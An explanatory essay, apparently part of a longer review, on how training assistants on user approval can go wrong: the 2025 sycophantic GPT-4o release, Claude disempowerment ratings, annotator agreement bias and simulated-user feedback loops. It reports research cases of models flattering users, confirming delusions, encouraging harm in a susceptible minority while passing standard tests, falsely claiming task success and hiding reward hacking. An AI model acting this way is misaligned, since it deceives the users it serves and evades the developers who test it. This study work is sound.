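In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users in an A/B test had responded well to it. Within days, OpenAI withdrew that version for sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI gave two accounts of the episode, and New York Times reporters later wrote a third, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

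### The GPT-4o update

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one model. Like Meta, OpenAI uses several weighted rewards in reinforcement learning. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

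OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Han and colleagues had suggested exploring retention as a signal beyond hearts, but here retention also favoured the sycophantic model.

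Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with the model. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between good numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

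The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each chat. The next day it began returning everyone to an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

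The good A/B results are consistent with the public complaints. An average can rise even if a minority strongly dislikes the change, and a compliment that pleases someone once can grate with repetition. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### How much the thumbs reward contributed

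OpenAI would know what it changed, what its tests found and when it acted, but it is much less certain about the cause. In the second account, its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams found the cause, which was too much weight on the exchanges users had liked.

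No published test isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, which would require training the same model with and without it and comparing how often each version flatters people. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but changes that pass separately can still make a model flattering when combined. Suppose the primary reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 0.06 points higher with any two of the changes, but 0.06 points lower with all three.

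The thumbs reward may also not have been the whole cause. The late-March version that OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have affected the March version, but it isn't clear how new the reward was. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time. But OpenAI's first account describes such data as a normal part of how it trains its models.

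Memory may also contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen stored information about users worsen it in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Later research at Meta found a general effect in other models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to invite agreement when a good answer would push back. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

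Linking the update to serious harm is harder still. The Times counted almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died and nine others went to hospital. The April version was publicly available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the events the newspaper describes from the spring and summer.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B tests looked good. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

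In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details of either. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. The withdrawn model had done well on the daily measure.

For GPT-5, released the same month, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. The results from real traffic are more persuasive, because a model trained against such a score should do well on a similar test. In early A/B tests, the main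 model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

This remedy adds a reward that opposes flattery, much as Meta balanced its reward for hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A developer can use it and still train on approval. OpenAI, for example, still trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers each message, partly on which responses people prefer and when they switch models. The router is also trained on measured correctness, which should limit any drift towards the more agreeable model.

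Approval can also influence a product through business targets. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

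### How users rated Claude when it might have misled them

Flattery is only one reason users may approve of answers that don't benefit them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might undermine a person's judgement, which they call disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show this directly, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

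The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
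|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. This standard is lenient, since a mild case that the model rates as moderate still counts as agreement. The analysis of users' approval groups moderate and severe cases together, so it would include that mild case.

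For that analysis, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample average. The pattern was consistent across topics.

Some conversations also showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's guidance. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The share of thumbs-up ratings was below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

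This result may not mean that people withdraw their approval once they see the consequences, because the way the researchers identified these cases explains part of it. Expressions of regret were among the signs of a distorted action, and someone who has just written that they regret following Claude's advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Signs of an adopted belief included statements like "you've opened my eyes", which a grateful user would write. The cases of distorted action also exclude anyone who sent a message Claude drafted and never mentioned it again, whether it went well or badly.

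Collecting ratings later still leaves the problem raised by the finding about false beliefs. A user who regrets a message can say so a week later, but one who has come to believe in a conspiracy would probably still recommend the chatbot that confirmed it.

### Who rated, and what they were rating

Users chose whether to rate these conversations, and Anthropic says the sample probably over-represents very good and very bad experiences. This self-selection alone could explain the higher approval if satisfied users are especially likely to leave a rating after emotional conversations.

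Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody saw a less disempowering answer from Claude for comparison. Sharma and colleagues argue more modestly that if users had noticed the potential for disempowerment and disliked it, the ratings should have reflected that.

Some of the approval may also be deserved. In a related experiment, the researchers had Claude respond to invented prompts and used a model to judge whether each answer supported disempowerment. In one prompt, a tired user who hadn't eaten and had a report due at five wrote "just decide for me". An answer that told the user to stop and eat counted as disempowering. Another gave the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation best and asked what sounded doable. Plenty of people would reasonably prefer the first answer.

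That experiment tested whether Anthropic's own reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, shared the preference for disempowering answers seen in users' ratings. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts, and the researchers selected the ones the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference that the raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to select against disempowering answers either.

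The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause. Claude may be making fewer basic mistakes for users to report, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. If so, thumbs data will become a worse training signal as models improve, because less of it will concern errors that users can recognise.

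### Why approval can mislead, and where it still helps

A user's rating is good evidence when the user can tell, when rating the answer, whether it is right. A programmer who has just run the suggested code often can. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative can't check the answer, and may strongly prefer a particular one. People in that position will tend to err in favor of the answer they hoped for. Collecting more ratings won't cancel out these errors as it would random ones, and training on the ratings rewards a model for telling users what they hope to hear.

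Defenders of user feedback usually argue that a thumbs-down still catches many failures. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The BlenderBot 3 data supports this, since crowdworkers approved of far fewer of the messages users had marked off topic than of the unrated ones. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly for learning from what people reject. It argues that a model trained on what people prefer will learn to agree with the user, however much data it gets, because agreement looks like quality.

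But training only on rejections wouldn't remove the bias, because users also reject correct answers they don't like, as the headphone buyer may have done. The users who had adopted false beliefs mostly didn't complain, so their conversations would rarely enter the data. A thumbs-down is more useful for choosing which answers a person should check, because that person can tell whether the answer was wrong or just unwelcome.

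### Whether paid annotators are less biased

Defenders of user feedback can also point out that paid annotators like agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three public datasets of people's choices between answers. They selected conversations in which the user made a claim, then had a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. They also labelled whether the claim was valid. The model matched the majority human judgement on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

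| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So crowdworkers and the public favoured agreement about equally overall. Much of this preference was appropriate, because many of the claims were valid. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both datasets.

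The two groups differed more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In these cases the public strongly favoured agreement, while the crowdworkers favoured it only slightly. As the stakes rose, the public's preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points to 16.3, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own questions, so the results fit a suggestion in the AI newsletter Interconnects that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

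The comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets contain different questions and answers from different models. The results for particular kinds of claim may rest on little more than 100 examples each, which would leave a margin of error of well over ten points. All three datasets record choices between answers, whereas a product usually collects a click on a single answer. Still, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* claims that sycophancy is an unavoidable result of learning from preferences, and the small gap in Community Alignment suggests otherwise. The choice of raters and what they are asked to judge seem to matter.

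Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with one trained using judges whose instructions played those values down. The first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect.

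Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if, among the answers the original model would give, agreement tends to go with a higher reward. Suppose that when a user believes something false, raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a reward difference of

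$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

If all answers that agree with a false belief earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another, the ideal RLHF model multiplies the original odds of agreeing by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. $\Delta$ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, as it does in DPO. With $\Delta$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. A model that used to agree 10% of the time would now agree 45% of the time. One that used to agree 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.7%, so a model is safer on subjects where it already reliably corrects people.

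In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above its original level. They define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, so a developer would first have to identify which users are mistaken. A thumbs-up doesn't identify them, because users may click it whether or not their beliefs are true.

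## Experiments with simulated users over many rounds

After a developer trains a model on user feedback, users react to the new model's answers, and those reactions become the next round of training data. This loop can turn a small difference in ratings into a large change in the model's behaviour.

Suppose an assistant gives warm answers half the time and plain answers the other half, and the two kinds are equally good. Users click thumbs-up on 1.2% of the warm answers and 1.0% of the plain ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the warm ones earn 60 thumbs-up and the plain ones 50. If the developer trains the model to copy the liked answers, it will then be warm 60 times in 110, or about 55% of the time. The next batch contains more warm answers to begin with, so they make up a still larger share of the liked ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 1.2/1.0, so after $n$ rounds

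$$\text{share of warm answers} = \frac{1.2^n}{1 + 1.2^n}$$

After ten rounds, the odds of a warm answer are about 6.2 to 1, so 86% of the answers are warm. At the pace of Cursor's Tab model, ten rounds would take less than a day.

The overall thumbs-up rate rises from 1.10% to 1.17%, which looks like progress on a dashboard even though the answers are no better. Plain answers also become harder to evaluate, because they would get only about 14 thumbs-up in the next 10,000 answers.

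The drift compounds because the developer counts likes without adjusting for how often users saw each kind of answer. Dividing the likes for each kind by the number of times it was shown, as Campos and colleagues did, would keep the share of warm answers at about 55% in every round, though the original tilt towards warmth would remain. The example also assumes that click rates never change, but real users might tire of warmth.

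Researchers have used language models to simulate the users in such a loop, because running it on real people would be expensive, and hard to justify if the answers might become harmful.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies as those users might. They then used KTO to train the chat model on the conversations rated especially good or bad, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

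| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
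| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to reward it, so the result shows how such ratings affect training but doesn't measure how often real people give them. In the advice setting, simulated users who chose the harmful action then had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic.

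A second experiment, in the therapy setting, relied on the weaker assumption that only some users were susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else sound advice. It could also do this when the notes didn't call anyone gullible, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups. In a product, stored memories of earlier chats could provide the same kind of clue.

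Encouraging only the susceptible 2% of users earns the model the most approval, because the other 98% would rate it lower if it encouraged them too. This behavior is also hard to detect, since a developer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with susceptible users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

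Two remedies worked only partly. The first was to mix safety data into the training set, where it made up as much as 75% of the examples. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to question whether the user should travel at all, which the filter was worse at catching. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

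Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after feedback training. The later GPT-4o incident showed that real users can approve of flattery, but it is not evidence that the model had singled out susceptible people.

### What later experiments changed

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave a model summaries of a user's past conversations, one of which revealed whether the user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. The user then asked about a delusional idea, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. The model earned a higher reward for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users sensible answers.

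The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. It learned to agree with trusting users, but its chain of thought rarely explained why it treated them differently. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the system prompt to raise the reward. Prompts that produced frequent agreement with delusions usually stated this strategy explicitly. When another model deleted those instructions, the agreement became less common and the answers did better on the criteria the researchers actually cared about.

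A model can remove an exploit from a prompt by deleting text, which is an advantage over changing the weights. But in most runs the researchers told the prompt-writing model to look for ways to exploit the reward, and they told the deleting model which exploit to remove. In two of their three settings, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved.

The experiment supports the earlier finding that a model will treat users differently if the reward favours doing so. It adds no evidence about how many users would approve of having their delusions confirmed, because the approval came from a scoring rule. Trusting users also made up half of the examples, compared with as little as 2% in the earlier work.

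Training on users' approval can make a model misaligned even when the users want nothing harmful. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained a model on its own behaviour. When the model refused a harmful request, a simulated user praised the refusal. The researchers worked out how the model would have replied if it had already seen that praise, then trained it to reply that way without the praise. They repeated these steps with the updated model.

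Repeated rounds made the refusals less reliable. On one safety test, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters complied with 31% of harmful requests before training and up to 64% afterwards, even though the simulated users had instructions to accept refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the praise slightly changes the first few words of a reply, which safety training depends on heavily, and that repeated rounds make the change larger.

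They haven't established that cause. They also report each model at the stage of training where it scored worst on safety, excluding stages where more than 5% of its answers were nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't have the same effect. Still, their result suggests that filtering out bad ratings may not be enough to keep a loop safe.

### A small model that learns every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which studied small models that might run on a phone and learn from their owner. Such a model may never get a rating, so it has to work out from the owner's words, or from its own record of what it did, whether an attempt is worth learning from.

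Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each day the model tried 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to accept as lessons. Overnight, Kongsilp fine-tuned an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the new lessons and some recent ones, and the model used the updated adapter the next day. A regular exam on 50 other requests scored the model from 0 to 100. Kongsilp calls each run a life and ran 127 of them, lasting up to a year.

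The experiments compared five judges. The table gives average exam scores after 14 days with a simulated user who reacted plainly to each result. The score for the separate reader comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.

| Judge | What decides whether an attempt becomes a lesson | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user chose to give, with no risk of misreading it | 42 |
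| The model itself | Its review of its own attempt | 27 |
| The model and the user | The same review, with the user's words in view | 23 |
| Separate reader | A second model, which sees the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt | 40 |
| None | The model never learns | 14 |

A model that judged itself improved quickly and then got worse. After a week, its average score was 55 when it judged without the user's words and 45 when it saw them. Within another week, both averages had fallen by about half. Five runs in which the model saw the user's words when judging itself continued for a year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A single run judged by the true outcome scored 61 at the end of the year. Kongsilp tried other adapter designs, including some meant to protect what the model had already learned, but none stopped the decline.

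These comparisons don't fully isolate the judge's effect. Whenever any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got one retry. A successful retry went into training both as a lesson and paired with the failed attempt for DPO. Some of the decline could come from that extra training.

The exam scores also mostly measure whether the model buys anything at all. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something 99% of the time, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a life collapsed, the model had largely stopped buying.

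### When "thank you for trying" counts as success

The separate reader is another Qwen3-0.6B model, which stays frozen so that the learning model can't change how reactions are scored. It gives each reaction a score or marks it as unclear, and the learning model doesn't learn from unclear reactions. Kongsilp built three versions, and the table shows five lives with each.

| Version | How it decides | Simulated user | Scores on day 14 |
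|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gives one score, learned mainly from labelled reactions in real chats | Plain | One life at 6, four at 34–59 |
| Second | Gives one score, learned from a larger model's labels | Realistic | Three lives at 0–3, the others at 55 and 57 |
| Third | First asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, then scores it | Realistic | One life at 0, four at 53–60 |

The plain user used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, or said nothing. The realistic user could also complain politely, answer vaguely, move on without comment, or thank the model and give up. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second reader gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

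Three of these five lives with the second reader collapsed after a first night that included one to three such lessons. In each, the model had learned to copy an attempt that ended without a purchase. This made further failures more likely, and those failures produced more polite thanks for the reader to misread. Over the 14 days, 96–100% of the lessons in these three lives were failures. Kongsilp then ran five more lives with the second reader, training only after five new lessons had come in and giving long attempts no extra weight. Two of these five still collapsed.

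A rough calculation shows why the first night was so dangerous. If the model bought as rarely in practice as it did in exams, about 24 of its first 30 attempts would end without a purchase. The realistic user's settings turn roughly half of those, about 12, into polite give-ups. In a later test, the second reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for successes. At that rate, the first night would produce about two false lessons.

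The third reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort does not count as one. This reader misread only 1.0% of the same reactions. At that rate, about one first night in nine would contain a false lesson, and in the experiment this happened in one of the five lives. That life's score fell to 0 after it learned from a single reaction in which the user gave up. However, the third reader also recognised fewer genuine approvals, counting 59% of plain acceptances as approval, compared with 70% for the second version.

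This test wasn't entirely fair, because Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and the labelling guide included an example almost identical to the shopper's thanks.

For two weeks, the other four lives stayed close to the lives that learned from true outcomes, which remained near 62 for all 60 days. The four then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures, but they learned only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome lives.

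Kongsilp leaves the cause open but doubts that it was too few lessons, since lives with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains until day 14. That is weak evidence, because the lives that later faded were also doing well on day 14. Repetition may be part of the cause, since each night's training included the 40 to 50 most recent lessons. At two new lessons a day, the model would train on each one for about three weeks, compared with two or three days at 20 a day. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, a test that would help identify the cause.

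### When the customer can't see the result

Even a model that interpreted feedback perfectly would still depend on what the user knows. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the model changes bookings and orders and a program checks the final database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the database.

The third reader mostly understood these customers correctly. They were sincerely grateful, but often for work that the model hadn't done or had done wrongly. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect, and the reader gave it the top score. In 80% of the 444 conversations that became lessons, the model had failed but the customer had thanked it.

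In three lives, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed an average of 23% of exam tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. On airline tasks, which the model practised every day, the average fell from 25% to 2%. In the three lives that learned from true outcomes, the average on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%.

The comparison across all exam tasks is less clear. The true-outcome lives' scores also fell, from 23% to 13%, and with three lives in each group, the difference between that 13% and the other group's 4% could be chance. Nearly three-quarters of the true-outcome lives' correct lessons came from airline tasks, so they may have improved on those tasks at the expense of other skills. The smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model didn't collapse when it learned from customers' reactions.

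Misreading a polite user and trusting an uninformed one add the same kind of failure to the training data, but they need different remedies. If the headphone buyer writes "thanks for trying" after the assistant fails to arrange a refund, a better reader could recognise that the buyer has given up. But if the assistant says the refund is on its way when it never sent the request, and the buyer replies "perfect, thank you", reading the message more carefully won't help, because the buyer means it. The developer has to check the payment system or wait to see whether the buyer comes back to complain.

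The same problem would affect a human annotator who read only the conversation. It would also affect thumbs-up ratings, because the buyer would have good reason to give one.

Kongsilp's model trained on failures that happened to please customers. The problem can be much worse, as in Williams and colleagues' booking setting, where the model got bad ratings for admitting the error and good ones for hiding it, so training pushed it towards lying.

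### Did the failed lessons cause the collapses?

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons usually scored lower on the final exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score.

This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying produces only failures, so its later lessons are likely to be failures whatever caused the collapse. The lives judged by true outcomes also strengthen the correlation, since they all had high scores and no failed lessons. Without them, it is −0.61. Among the lives in which the model judged itself, the share of failed lessons differed little between good and bad results, so failed lessons may not be the main reason those lives declined.

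The first night gives better evidence, because every life starts from about the same level. Seven of the 20 WebShop lives with a separate reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. Of the other thirteen, one never learned anything and ended at 6, while the rest ended at 28 or higher. Kongsilp didn't choose at random which lives received a failed lesson, but the difference is hard to explain unless those lessons caused it. Adding one failed attempt to the first night of some randomly chosen lives would show whether they did.

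### How closely simulated users resemble people

Kongsilp decided how often the simulated WebShop user would give up politely, and the results depend on that choice. If real shoppers complain more bluntly than the simulated user, the second reader would make fewer mistakes with them.

Kongsilp's simulated customers came from τ²-bench and may have been too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The simulated users objected less when something went wrong, and many of the models gave more favourable ratings than people did. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that simulated customers can also reveal information too early, invent facts or end a conversation too soon. With real customers, failures might have made up less than 80% of the lessons. But real customers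 couldn't have seen the database either, so the problem doesn't depend on the simulation.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the assistant's success rate on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, compared with tests with people in four countries.

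*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of simulated and real users. In the study, 530 people talked to four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each person, using their background and stated values. On average, the simulated users put the four versions in the same order as the real ones. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

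Kirk and colleagues also found that when people talked with a chatbot and either side became more flattering, the other tended to follow. With simulated users, more flattery from the user made the chatbot's next reply less flattering. A simulation can therefore get the direction of a feedback loop wrong, as well as its speed.

The human data supports the simulations on the main question, though the effect was much milder than in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Two of the chatbots had been trained on ratings given two years earlier by a larger group that included these participants. They were about half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale than the versions without that training, and people preferred more sycophantic answers even after the researchers controlled for length. The chatbots had only one round of this training, so the result doesn't show what would happen over ten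 rounds.

Better simulations may be possible. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used logs of real conversations to train simulated users that produce private thoughts and a rating as well as a spoken reply. Such a user could be disappointed and still say thank you, the case Kongsilp had to write by hand.

### What carries over to large products

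Kongsilp's sudden collapses depended on very small batches. With a separate reader, a life learned from at most six attempts on its first night, so one failure could make up most of the training data. Among a million ratings, one misread thank-you would hardly matter. A consistent error would still matter, because if 80% of approved answers are failures, a million of them include 800,000 failures.

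A product that already works well also has an advantage over Kongsilp's untrained shopper. When most attempts succeed, users have fewer failures to be polite about, so a smaller share of the lessons the same reader accepts would be bad. This advantage would not apply to hard or unfamiliar tasks.

Larger models may judge their own work better, which Kongsilp didn't test, but they can also learn more from the feedback, so they aren't necessarily safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated their experiment on six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, using the single word "Excellent" in place of a simulated user's comments. The loss of safety grew with each increase in size. The smallest model became slightly safer on some measures, while the largest model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by 64 percentage points on one test. Their method differs from training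 on accepted attempts, so these results don't predict how a larger version of Kongsilp's model would behave, but they do suggest that experiments on very small models can understate a problem. None of these teams tested a leading commercial model in such a loop.

Companies also test a model before they release it. Kongsilp kept each night's adapter regardless of its exam score, even when the score fell almost to zero the next morning. A developer could have restored the previous adapter, much as Cursor releases a new version of Composer only if it passes a set of tests. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would also catch a slow decline.

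These checks need tasks with known outcomes and catch only the behaviour that the tests cover. The model that encouraged harmful behaviour in 2% of its users did as well as the original on standard tests, so a developer would have to include users like those 2% in the tests to see the difference.

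## Using ratings to change which documents are retrieved

Ratings can change an assistant's answers without changing its language model, by changing which documents the search engine retrieves. For example, the same model is more likely to answer a question about returns correctly if the search engine finds the right returns policy.

### Training a separate ranking model

One way to improve the search is to train a reranker, a smaller model that reorders the documents a search engine has found. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained one in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* with FeedbackQA, a dataset of ratings on answers about Covid-19. The answers were passages from the websites of the World Health Organization and four countries' public authorities. Paid crowdworkers saw a question with the search model's top two passages, rated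 each on a four-point scale from "bad" to "excellent", and explained their ratings.

For each new question, the search model picked five passages, and the reranker estimated how likely people were to rate each one excellent. The system added this estimate to the search model's score. The right passage then came first for 66.6% of test questions, up from 64.8%. But a reranker trained only on the original questions and their correct passages reached 66.0%, so having a reranker accounted for much of the gain. A reranker trained on both the ratings and the original data reached 68.0%.

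Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.7% on Canadian questions, although the training data included no ratings of Canadian answers. It fell from 81.2% to 77.1% on WHO questions, but that test set has only about 140 questions, so the fall amounts to about six questions.

The workers' explanations didn't contribute to these gains. A reranker that wrote an explanation before giving its rating was slightly less accurate, so Li and colleagues used one that predicted ratings alone. Explanations written by the trained model did help readers, who judged answers correctly 82% of the time with them and 69% without.

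### How FLAIR turns ratings into votes

A reranker needs plenty of labelled data and must be retrained as the documents change. Microsoft's FLAIR avoids both requirements by storing ratings and using them as votes. *FLAIR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's use in Copilot DECO, an internal assistant that helps thousands of Microsoft engineers with coding, debugging and outages.

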